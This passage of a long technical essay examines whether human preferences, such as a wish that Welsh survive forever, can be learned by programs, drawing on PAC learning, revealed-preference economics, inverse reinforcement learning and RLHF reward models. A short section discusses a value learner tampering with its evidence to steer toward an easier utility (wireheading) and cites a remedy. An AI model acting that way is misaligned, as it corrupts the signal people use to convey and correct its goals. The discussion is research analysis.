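Their proof uses a pair of environments, which we can illustrate with the Welsh language. Each year that Welsh is fragile, a government funds one of two programs, A or B. In world 1, each year of funding A has probability p of making Welsh secure forever, and each year of funding B has probability p of killing it. In world 2, the effects are swapped. Otherwise, in both worlds, the language stays fragile. The best policy is to fund A every year in world 1 and B every year in world 2, and Welsh then survives with probability 1.

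Under any given policy, the fragile state eventually ends in both worlds, in a year when the government is funding either A or B. If it is funding A, Welsh survives in world 1 and dies in world 2, and if it is funding B, the reverse happens. The policy's chances of success in the two worlds therefore add up to exactly 1. It can't do better than 50 percent in both, so for any ε below 1/2 it is ε-optimal in at most one.

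The learner therefore has to find out which world it is in, and it can do that only by seeing the fragile state end. The probability that this doesn't happen in N tries is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. If it doesn't happen, the learner has seen exactly what it would have seen in the other world, so in at least one world it picks a bad policy at least half the time. To keep the probability of failure down to δ in both worlds, it needs

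N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 1,609 tries if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No number of tries fixed in advance is enough for every p. After a million tries with p at one in a billion, the learner has at most a 0.1 percent chance of having seen anything informative, so in one of the worlds its chance of finding a good policy is at most 50.05 percent.

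A deadline removes the problem, even though it doesn't help the learner find out which world it is in. If only the first 459 years mattered and p were one in a billion, Welsh would almost certainly still be fragile at the end whichever program the government funded, so choosing the wrong one would make almost no difference. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) make the general point in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. A small change in the transition probabilities makes only a small difference to a discounted goal or one with a deadline, but it can make a very large difference to goals that use "always" or "eventually".

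The same construction works for every formula that isn't finitary. Each of these formulas has either a repeating pattern of events that satisfies it if continued forever, though later events could violate it at any time, or a pattern that violates it if continued forever, though later events could satisfy it at any time. Yang and colleagues make the fragile state repeat this pattern. The construction doesn't work for finitary formulas, such as "a is true for the next 100 steps" or "someone presses within N days". Because a formula has only two values, being finitary is the same as being continuous, and the learnable LTL goals are exactly the computable ones.

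Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on the goal "eventually, reach the good state" in this kind of environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. All of them could learn the right action, but the number of steps needed to reach a 90 percent success rate rose steeply as p fell.

### What the theorems imply about human preferences

The negative theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a learner can still succeed. A learner that wants Welsh to survive forever may well see early on what each program does. If very small values of p are unlikely, it also has a good chance of learning the right policy within a reasonable time. The theorem is also no evidence that people lack such preferences, because a person who knew nothing about the two programs would be in the same position as the learner.

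The difficulty also doesn't come from having a utility that no program can evaluate. If the agent knows the transition probabilities of a finite MDP, a program can find the best policy for any LTL goal. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues explain the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). The program first finds the states from which some policy achieves the goal with probability 1, which depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. It then maximizes the chance of reaching one of those states. This works even for the wish that people go on making new music forever, which is not limit-computable. In Kosoy's example, the expected utility was uncomputable because a random program with unlimited memory controlled the button, and a finite MDP can't represent such a program.

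Under the theorem's assumptions, the learner can return to the starting state any number of times, and even this isn't enough. People who care about a real language have a harder problem, because they can't start again after it dies. They would learn the most about the wrong program by seeing the language die, which is what they most want to avoid.

### Knowing more about the environment

People usually know something about the odds they face, and several kinds of partial knowledge restore the guarantee. The simplest is a known lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If every possible result of an action in a given state has at least a 1 percent chance each time, a learner that tries the action there 459 times without seeing a particular result can rule that result out with 99 percent confidence. (The discounting example gave the same number because it uses the same equation.)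 In the two worlds for Welsh, a learner that knows a lower limit on p can work out how long to keep looking.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use such a limit to learn which transitions are possible, which lets them turn any LTL goal into the simpler task of reaching some states while avoiding others. Their learner works in episodes, and its regret is the gap between the best possible chance of success and the chance it actually had, summed over all episodes. They show that after K episodes the regret has grown at most about as fast as √K. The average gap therefore shrinks towards zero, and a user can stop when the bound on it is small enough. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many episodes.

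Perez and colleagues assume instead that the learner is given the environment's ε-recurrence time, which measures how soon the environment's long-run behavior can be observed. It is the number of steps after which the agent has probably settled into a set of states it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. With this number, their algorithm can learn any LTL goal from a number of samples polynomial in the recurrence time, the size of the MDP, 1/ε and 1/δ. The algorithm assumes that an action leads to success until it has tried that action often enough, which makes it explore.

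A lower limit on the probabilities also gives an upper limit on the recurrence time, but not always a useful one. With S states and a minimum probability of p, the formula of Perez and colleagues is

T ≤ 2S × log(ε/2) / log(1 − pˢ),

where the exponent s is also the number of states. For ten states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 600 billion steps. Most environments of that size are much faster, but a learner that knew only the minimum probability would have to allow for the slowest.

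To learn to pursue a goal of the form "eventually, reach the target", it is enough to know roughly how long successful runs take on average. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee call this average the expected conditional distance in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*. If it is 100 days, at most 1 percent of successful runs can take longer than 10,000 days, or the average would be higher. So the learner can replace "eventually" with "within 10,000 days" and miss at most 1 percent of the successful runs. In the two worlds for Welsh, the average wait is 1/p years, so knowing it is equivalent to knowing p.

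*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this to two players with opposite goals, who learn separately and can't see each other's states. Each learns a nearly optimal strategy if both take part honestly in the learning phase. Otherwise, the player who wants to avoid the target could end every practice game immediately by going straight to it, and the other player would learn nothing.

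All these guarantees concern either the final policy or average performance during learning. They aren't enough if failures during learning are unacceptable. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) describes a learner that meets a temporal constraint with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The method requires advance information about which results of each action are possible and which are very likely.

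### Substitutes for the goal

Another approach changes the goal without giving the learner any more knowledge. In geometric LTL, each "always" or "eventually" has a fixed chance of expiring at every step, after which what happens no longer matters to it. Yang and colleagues prove that these goals are computable and therefore learnable. A single "eventually" with a 1 percent chance of expiring has the familiar horizon of 459 steps for an error of 1 percent. Their bound for a formula with two such words is 46,050 steps, because it allows enough time for both to expire at the same step.

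An "eventually" that expires is a form of discounting, and it can reverse a choice. Suppose action A reaches the target with probability 0.001 each day, so it will certainly succeed eventually, and action B reaches it tomorrow with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. Someone who only wants to reach the target eventually should choose A. But if success on day t is worth 0.99ᵗ, A is worth about 0.09 and B about 0.5. The agent chooses A only if the discount factor is above about 0.999. If A were slower, the factor would have to be higher, so no single factor is right for every environment. Majumdar and colleagues likewise object that nobody knows in advance what factor a discounted substitute for LTL requires.

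Long-run average reward doesn't favor early success, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) shows that it can replace any LTL goal without changing which policies are best. The rewards have to depend on the past, though. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the rewards don't depend on the past, a car that visits once and then drives along the road forever gets the same average as a car that never visits, because one visit doesn't affect the long-run average. A reward machine that counts the visits can reward the first car and not the second.

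This substitute preserves the goal, so it can't make the goal PAC-learnable. Long-run averages aren't PAC-learnable either, and as utilities they aren't even limit-computable. But the substitute lets people use existing algorithms for average reward, which can succeed in the limit.

### Optimal from some stage on

Le and colleagues give an algorithm that works in rounds. In round k, it learns a nearly optimal policy for a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, with an error of at most 1/k and a probability of failure of at most 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. The number of policies that depend only on the current state of the environment and the reward machine is also finite, so once the error is small enough and the discount factor high enough, every successful round returns an exactly optimal one. Like the guesses of a program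 for a limit-computable utility, the learner's policies are therefore right from some round on, but the learner cannot detect when it has reached that round.

Palasamudram and colleagues get a similar result for "eventually, reach the target" by guessing the missing knowledge. At stage k, their learner assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ, and it halves the error and the chance of failure it allows. At some stage the assumption becomes true and stays true. Once the allowed error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, the learner returns a non-optimal policy only finitely many times.

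They also calculate how small that gap can be. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, their formula allows a gap of about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the permitted error doesn't get that small until stage 193. In their tests on nine standard problems, the policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of these problems, the learner's upper and lower bounds on its chance of success began to converge only around stage 16. A user who waited for the bounds to confirm the policy would have kept training for many stages after the learner had found the best one.

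## Recovering a utility function from choices

The learners described so far knew their goal and had to find out how the world works, but in value learning the machine has to work out the goal from what people choose. Economists have long had a similar problem, because they can see what people buy but not how much they value it. Some have asked when a program can compute the utility function behind the choices.

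### Choosing from a continuum

A choice function takes a menu, which is a set of options, and returns the best options on it. Economic theory usually allows a continuum of options, since a shopper could buy any quantity of flour. In 1974, the political scientist Gerald Kramer proved that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can't carry out a rational choice function over infinitely many options, even if every menu is finite. Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, asked whether a Turing machine could do better. ("Recursive" is an older word for computable.)

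Lewis distinguishes between representing a choice function and realizing it. Representing one requires only separate programs that generate the options, rank them, list the menus and list the sets of chosen options. Realizing it also requires a single program that decides whether a given set is what the function would choose from a given menu. Lewis argues that over a continuum of options this problem is recursively unsolvable, meaning no program can solve it, except for trivial choice functions. He returned to the subject in *On effectively computable realizations of choice functions* (1985).

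Much of the difficulty comes from how Lewis encodes the options. A quantity can have infinitely many digits, so he names it by the number of a program that generates fractions closer and closer to it. No program can always tell whether a number is such a name, because that depends on whether the program it refers to keeps producing fractions forever. Even before any options are compared, recognizing the names of the chosen ones is therefore a second-level question, like whether a program halts on every input.

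The way menus are encoded can make even a simple preference hard to act on. Suppose larger whole numbers are better, and each menu comes as a program that checks whether a given number is on it. For any program P, we can make a menu that contains 0, and also contains n if P halts after exactly n steps. Checking whether n is on this menu only requires running P for n steps. But 0 is the best option exactly when P never halts, so no program can choose correctly from all such menus. If each menu came as a written list, a program could pick the largest number.

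Lewis gives an example with the same preference and the menus {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and concludes that no program can realize the choices. This conclusion can't be right if the menus are written lists, because the best option on menu number j is j. A program that can compare any two options can find the best one on any finite menu. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about people, who choose from menus they can read. Lewis also warns against inferring that computable rational choice doesn't exist. He thinks the theorem shows that lists of menus and choices contain too little information for a program to match them.

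### Shoppers with computable preferences

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, consider a consumer who ranks bundles of goods, where every quantity is a number that a program can approximate. They call the preference computable if some program, given two bundles, outputs "yes" exactly when the first is strictly better. The program is allowed to run forever if the bundles are equally good, because in general no program can confirm an exact tie.

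They prove that a preference of this kind is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function. To construct the utility, a program lists bundles with fractional quantities, no two of them equally good, and assigns each a fraction between 0 and 1, with better bundles getting larger fractions. To evaluate any other bundle, it keeps searching the list for better and worse bundles. Their fractions give upper and lower bounds that converge to the bundle's utility.

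This equivalence can't be taken for granted. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu guarantees a utility function for continuous preferences, but *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) shows that the theorem can fail in a computable setting.

Even with a computable utility, a program may be unable to find the best bundle a shopper can afford. The logician Georg Kreisel's work provides examples in which no best bundle has computable quantities. Richter and Wong exclude these cases by assuming that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. If each budget also has only one best bundle, a program can compute it from the prices and the shopper's income. With the menu given as these few numbers, a program can therefore realize the shopper's choices over a continuum, which it could not do with Lewis's encoding.

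An economist who sees only purchases has to infer preferences from them. If someone buys x when they could have afforded y, they reveal that they prefer x to y. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids cycles, such as revealing a preference for x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the classical theory, choices that satisfy this axiom always fit some preference ranking. If a program can also compute those choices, one might expect them to fit a computable ranking.

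Richter and Wong show that this is false for infinitely many budgets. Their counterexample is a buying rule from earlier work by Leonid Hurwicz and Richter. The rule is computable, always spends the whole income, and satisfies the Strong Axiom. Let x be one unit of the first good and none of the second. The rule's choices reveal a preference for x over a certain bundle y, and for y over every bundle in a sequence that converges to x. Any utility function that fits these choices is therefore discontinuous at x, so no program can compute it.

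The shopper is another case in which a person's behavior is computable but their utility is not. The wish that Welsh never die out has a similar jump, but that wish concerns an endless future, while the shopper's case involves only two goods and a rule that a program can follow.

### Measuring utility with gambles

Purchases show only which bundles are better, not by how much. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how preferences between gambles can supply the missing numbers. Their theorem assumes three axioms:

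- A person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If Q is at least as good as P, this remains true when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions.
- If Q lies between P and R in preference, some mixture of P and R is no better than Q, and another is no worse.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. A scientist would need that function to predict the person's choices, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, adds a condition under which a program can find the function.

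The condition is that the preference be "computable continuous". First, the preference must be continuous, so that if one gamble is better than another, every gamble close enough to the first is also better than the second. Second, for any simple gamble, a program must be able to list everything strictly better than it and everything strictly worse. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, all from a standard list, and its probabilities are fractions.

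To extract the utility, we choose two simple gambles, R and S, where S is better, and give R a utility of 0 and S a utility of 1. A mixture that yields S with probability q and R otherwise then has a utility of q. Any gamble D has a utility above q if it is better than this mixture and below q if it is worse.

If D is exactly as good as the mixture, a search for a strict preference never ends. A program can avoid this by running two searches at once. If D lies between R and S, one search checks whether D is better than the mixture with q = 1/3, and the other checks whether D is worse than the mixture with q = 2/3. At least one of these must be true, so at least one search ends and eliminates a third of the range. The program then repeats this on the remaining range. After 12 rounds, the range is (2/3)¹², or less than 1 percent, of its original width.

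The method also works when D is better than S or worse than R. If a 1/4 chance of D, with R otherwise, is better than S for certain, then D has a utility above 4. If D is worse than R, we can mix it with S. For example, if a gamble that yields D with probability 2/3 and S with probability 1/3 is worse than R, then D has a utility below −1/2. The utility of a single outcome is the utility of the gamble that yields it for certain. The only arbitrary choices are which gambles count as 0 and 1.

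The converse, that every computable utility gives a computable continuous preference over gambles, is not known to hold in general. Lopez-Wild proves that it does when the space of outcomes is computably compact. A space is computably compact if, whenever a program lists open regions that together cover it, a program can find finitely many of them that already cover it. Endless strings of 0s and 1s form such a space. So someone who satisfies the three axioms and cares about histories written as such strings has a computable utility exactly when they have a computable continuous preference.

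The button preference satisfies all three axioms but isn't continuous. An even gamble between pressing on day one and never pressing has an expected utility of 0, and never pressing is worse than that gamble. A history whose only press comes on day n gets closer to never pressing as n grows, so continuity would require it to be worse than the gamble once n is large enough. But it is worth 10 for every n, so it is always better than the gamble.

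The preference can still be easy to elicit. Suppose the standard list contains the histories with finitely many presses, each described by the days of its presses. A program could then answer every question about simple gambles exactly as the person would, and the method above would give the right utility for every history on the list. Extending these values to histories that a program reads day by day is harder, because the program can never determine that no more presses will come.

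### What finitely many choices can show

The buying rule that no computable utility function explains requires infinitely many observations. Richter and Wong prove that a finite set of choices fits a computable utility function if the choices satisfy the Strong Axiom, the prices and quantities are computable, and the shopper always spends their whole income. Under this function, more of any good is always better.

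For some utility functions, finding the best affordable bundle of goods can be very slow. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove that if a data set of purchases fits any utility maximizer, it also fits one whose utility a fast algorithm can maximize. Purchases therefore can't show that a shopper is solving a hard problem, let alone an uncomputable one.

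The same is true of comparisons between histories. Suppose someone has ranked finitely many histories without contradicting themselves. Any two different histories differ on some day, so all of them have diverged by some day N. A program can read the first N days, look up the history's place in the ranking, and print a number that matches it. If the person has the button preference, a wish with a late enough deadline also fits all the comparisons, as it did for the histories short enough for a person to read about.

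A finite record of choices between gambles can't show that a utility function is uncomputable either, at least if the gambles have finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. Each comparison is a linear equation or inequality in the utilities of finitely many histories. If any real numbers satisfy all of these conditions, some rational numbers do too, and a program can store them in a table.

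A finite record of behavior therefore can't show that a preference is uncomputable. It can't show that a preference is computable either, because we can change any utility that fits the record into one that fits equally well but that no program can compute. We choose a prefix that none of the compared histories starts with. For histories that do start with it, we replace the utility with a rule that depends on whether anyone ever presses the button afterwards.

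Questions can still refute any particular computable hypothesis about someone with the button preference. A computable utility is continuous, so if it gives a first press on day n the same value for every n, it must give never pressing that value too. It therefore either wrongly treats never pressing as no worse than pressing on day one, or wrongly distinguishes a press on some day n from a press on day one. In the second case, a program can find such an n, and asking the person about it refutes the hypothesis. But after any finite number of questions, a computable utility with a later deadline will still fit the answers, so only an endless series of answers could rule out every computable utility.

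The person could also say that they don't care how late the press comes. This is better evidence than any list of comparisons, but only if we set aside the doubts of Kripke's skeptic about what the person means.

### Separating values from errors

Someone who wants to press the button but puts it off every day behaves just like someone who doesn't care about pressing it. More data would not help tell them apart, because the two people might do the same thing forever.

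*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that even complete knowledge of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify their reward function. The paper models a person as a reward function, which describes what they value, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all their biases. Any reward function fits any behavior, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that behavior.

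This could lead to bad results if the learner acts on its guess. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the true reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function that the observed behavior can't rule out gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, but that doesn't work here. A program that describes the person's behavior needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these pairs:

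| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always behaves as the person does | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |

Every pair that fits determines the behavior, so no pair can have a much shorter description than the behavior. In any reasonable programming language, these three are therefore among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of the person's values and biases is probably longer, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out that the person has the opposite values. If we reverse the reward function and make the planner pursue the reverse of the reward function it is given, the behavior stays the same and the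 description is hardly any longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", such as which kinds of behavior count as errors, that it can't derive from observation. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The problem arises even when every candidate reward function is easy to compute, so it doesn't depend on preferences being uncomputable. It also persists when the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, whereas an endless series of answers could rule out every computable explanation of the button preference.

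In much recent work, researchers assume a particular planner and ask how much of the reward function remains unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring rewards from behavior. The two fields have arrived at nearly the same model, in which people are more likely to take better actions but don't always take the best one. In the largest application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travelers' preferences among routes, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. So inferred rewards can be useful even though many reward functions can explain the same behavior.

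Under this model, we can say exactly which reward functions do so. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in each state. If every action in a state became better by the same amount, the behavior would not change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, behavior determines the reward function up to a "potential" Φ, which assigns a number to each state. In the standard form, the reward r(s, a) for action a in state s can be replaced by

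r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next state. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent is about to enter, and the next step subtracts it again. Over an endless future, everything cancels on average except the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same way.

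This ambiguity is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. If they change, the added terms may no longer cancel, and different actions can be optimal under the two reward functions. Researchers often choose one reward function by convention, for example by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state, but the convention isn't evidence that people value things that way. Additional structure can reduce the ambiguity. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) proves that, in games where rewards depend linearly on known features, the players' strategies determine a unique reward function exactly when they satisfy a rank condition, which roughly means that they supply enough independent equations.

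These results all assume that we know how people turn values into choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens when this assumption fails in a common method of training language models. Evaluators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model scores each answer to predict their choices. If evaluators are evenly split between two answers, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives both the same score. But one answer may be much better for a reason that few evaluators notice, such as a subtle error in the other.

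In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in quality and the evaluators' attention to it. Suppose the true qualities of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other differences. They choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent, and B over C 88 percent. The majority is right about every pair, but the standard model, fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, gives B the highest score because B beats C so often.

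More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this. Xing proves that for any quality scores and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies explains the data exactly, much as any reward function fits any behavior with a suitable planner. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, also contain cycles that are too large to be sampling noise and that no single scale of quality can reproduce.

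Response times and eye movements can provide information that the choices lack, as Xing illustrates with data from a perceptual task. They might help distinguish an evaluator who finds two answers equally good from one who has missed the difference. But to use them, a learner has to assume something about how a person's attention shows in their gaze or timing, and it can't check that assumption from the choices alone.

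## Value learners whose hypotheses are all computable

The usual methods of value learning consider only utilities that a program can evaluate. Those exclude a person's wish that Welsh never die out, so the learner will attribute some other preference to that person, however attentive they are and however many questions they answer. This differs from the problem of inattentive evaluators, who can mislead a learner even when the quality they are judging is easy to compute.

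### Averaging over candidate utilities

Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in 2011, in a paper called *Learning What to Value*. LessWrong's entry on *value learning* compares his agent to AIXI, except that it considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its probability. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h).

The outer sum runs over the histories h that could follow the action, and the inner sum runs over the candidate utilities u. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility, given the evidence in h.

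Suppose a machine can pay for either a Welsh school or a Welsh archive. It assigns a 70 percent probability to its owner caring mainly about speakers and 30 percent to its owner caring mainly about texts. The school is worth 10 to someone who cares about speakers and 2 to someone who cares about texts, while the archive is worth 1 and 10 respectively. The school's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the archive's is 3.7. If the machine asks its owner first and gets a reliable answer, it can always choose the option worth 10. Asking is therefore worth up to 10 − 7.6 = 2.4.

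Asking has value because P(u | h) depends on what the owner says in h, but this also means the agent may want to tamper with its evidence so that it points to a utility that is easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses this problem by allowing the agent only those actions that leave its belief about the true utility unchanged on average. In the paper's analogy, your belief about whether there is milk in the fridge should change when you see the milk, not when you decide to look.

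A program that follows Dewey's formula needs a list of candidates and a way to evaluate each one. In Dewey's version, every history ends at a fixed last step, which avoids the difficulty of an endless future. Everitt and Hutter study a single action and assume that the candidates are finite or can at least be listed. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives every finite history a utility between 0 and 1 and multiplies later utilities by weights that have a finite sum. One of his agents gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches a goal, with a weight of 2⁻ᵗ on step t. Reaching the goal ten steps later is then worth about a thousandth as much, although the goal has no deadline.

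Hibbard also wants the agent to apply its utility to a learned model of the world, not to its raw percepts, so that forged reports of Welsh speakers won't satisfy it. The designer still has to specify what counts as a Welsh speaker in terms that a program can match to the model.

No program can consider every possible utility function, or even list exactly the computable ones. Suppose a program lists computable utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. We can construct a utility that isn't on the list by first assigning 0 to the history in which nobody ever presses the button. If the first press comes on day n, we approximate uₙ for the history whose only press is on day n, closely enough to rule out either 2⁻ⁿ or −2⁻ⁿ as its value, and assign the number we ruled out. The new utility differs from every uₙ, and it is computable because a very late first press barely changes the value. So a learner of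 this kind always omits some computable utilities as well as all the uncomputable ones.

Averaging over the candidates can't make up for the missing ones. Suppose the only candidates are "someone presses the button within N days", for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each gives a utility of 10 if it comes true and −10 if not. A first press on day t meets every deadline of t days or more, and these deadlines have a total probability of 2¹⁻ᵗ. The average utility is therefore 20 × 2¹⁻ᵗ − 10, which is 10 for a press on day one, 0 on day two, −5 on day three and almost exactly −10 on day twenty, so a learner that is unsure about the deadline acts as if it were impatient. Other probabilities can make the average fall more slowly, but it always approaches −10, because the probability of a deadline later than day t shrinks to 0 as t grows.

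### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior. In the standard setting, the world has finitely many states and actions, and the person tries, perhaps imperfectly, to maximize a discounted sum of rewards for moving between states. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this setting. Such a sum is computable if a program can calculate the rewards and the discount factor, so the learner can never conclude that someone has the button preference.

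In an assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the person, so it often has reason to ask a question or wait. The game changes how the machine gathers evidence, but the standard version still discounts rewards, so it excludes the same preferences.

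*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes rewards that depend only on the current state, and suggests temporal logic or reward machines instead. But a reward machine that discounts its rewards still has a horizon, and temporal logic without discounting allows the uncomputable wishes again.

A wrong assumption about discounting can distort the learner's other inferences. In the earlier example, action A reaches a target with probability 0.001 each day, and action B reaches it tomorrow with probability 1/2 and otherwise never. Someone who cares only about whether the target is ever reached chooses A. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 values A at only about 0.09 and B at about 0.5, so the choice looks like a mistake. The learner can explain the choice by supposing that the person gets a reward of 0.006 for each day spent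 on A, which raises A's value to about 0.63. But that reward function also makes a similar project with no chance of success worth about 0.59 if it goes on forever, so the learner would prefer that project to B.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in a learner's discount factor can cause a large error in the reward function it infers. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of all policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking). If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, except in trivial worlds where actions have no effect.

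The reason is the ambiguity about potentials. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is 0.98. According to the learner's model, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward never changes behavior, so the evidence can't determine whether to include it. But with the person's discount factor, only 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancels out, which leaves an extra 0.01Φ(s′) at every step. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the machine gets an extra reward of 10 each time it enters that state, which may outweigh everything the person wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly proves that a small error in the discount factor can lead the learner to a reward function whose best policies are not the best for the person.

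These are worst cases, and a learner that considers fewer reward functions may avoid them. Still, Skalse and Abate mention that published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors of this kind are likely. Their theorem assumes that the person has a discount factor, but someone whose wish has no time limit has no discount factor for that wish, so any value the learner assumes is wrong.

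### Scores for finite texts

Developers of language models mostly learn preferences about texts. A reward model, as described by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives each completion of a prompt a single number. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer the first of two completions with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the comparisons that people actually made as probable as possible.

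According to *CDRRM* (2026), the field has since moved towards reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, often using a rubric (a list of criteria). Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubric-based rewards. Another language model, the verifier, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If two good features have weights of 5 and 3 and a dangerous omission has a weight of −4, an answer with the first good feature and the omission gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

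These scores come from programs that always stop, and the texts have a maximum length. Plesner and colleagues kept each prompt and response within 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶³’⁸⁴⁰ texts of that length. This number is finite, so any preference about the texts themselves is computable.

But people often care more about what happens after someone acts on a text than about the text itself. A rubric for language policy could include the criterion "this plan would keep Welsh alive forever". The criterion expresses the whole wish, with no deadline, but training depends only on whether the verifier outputs 0 or 1.

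Wrong verdicts may do less harm than expected. Plesner and colleagues found that the verifier that agreed best with leading models didn't always produce the best training results. Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best verifier on average and cost an estimated 98.8 percent less than grading with the leading models. Some weak verifiers, however, left the trained model worse than before. These results suggest that training can tolerate many scattered errors. They can't show that it tolerates errors all the judges share, because the leading models that graded the trained models read the same finite texts. If a plan for Welsh will fail in year 101 for a reason nobody has noticed, every judge may approve it.

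### When the true utility is missing

A learner that uses Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by how well that candidate fits the evidence. A candidate that starts at 0 therefore stays at 0, and the others share all the probability. Any finite record of consistent choices fits some computable utility function, so if the true one is uncomputable, the learner may never get evidence that it is missing from the candidates.

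If the person in the earlier deadline example says that a press on day 1,000 would be as good as one on day one, the learner rules out every deadline shorter than 1,000 days. Among the remaining deadlines, the probability halves with each extra day, so the learner now values a first press on day 1,000 at 10 and one on day 1,003 at −7.5. If the person gave the same answer about a later day, the drop would come later but be just as steep. If the initial probability of a deadline of at least t days were 1/t instead, the learner would value a press on day 2,000 at 0 after the answer about day 1,000, and the value would reach −7.5 only on day 8,000. The initial probabilities affect how far the learner extends its conclusions beyond the evidence, but it eventually stops caring in both cases.

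Predictive learners often succeed even when the truth is not among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter mention that one can treat AIXI's mixture as a practical way to combine predictions, without assuming that any of its hypotheses is true. A weather forecaster with a bad model can correct it every morning. A value learner can also test its predictions of what people will choose or say, but these tests may not reveal an error about the distant future, and by the time that future arrives, it may be too late to change the plan.

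### A hundred-year stand-in

How much harm this does depends on the wish. In the two invented cases below, the true utility is 1 if the wish comes true and 0 if not. The learner knows the correct probabilities but has settled on a stand-in that considers only the first 100 years.

In the first case, the person wants researchers to find a cure eventually. The stand-in gives 1 if they find it within 100 years. It never overstates the true value, because a cure found within 100 years also satisfies the person's preference. A plan that scores 0.9 therefore has a true value of at least 0.9.

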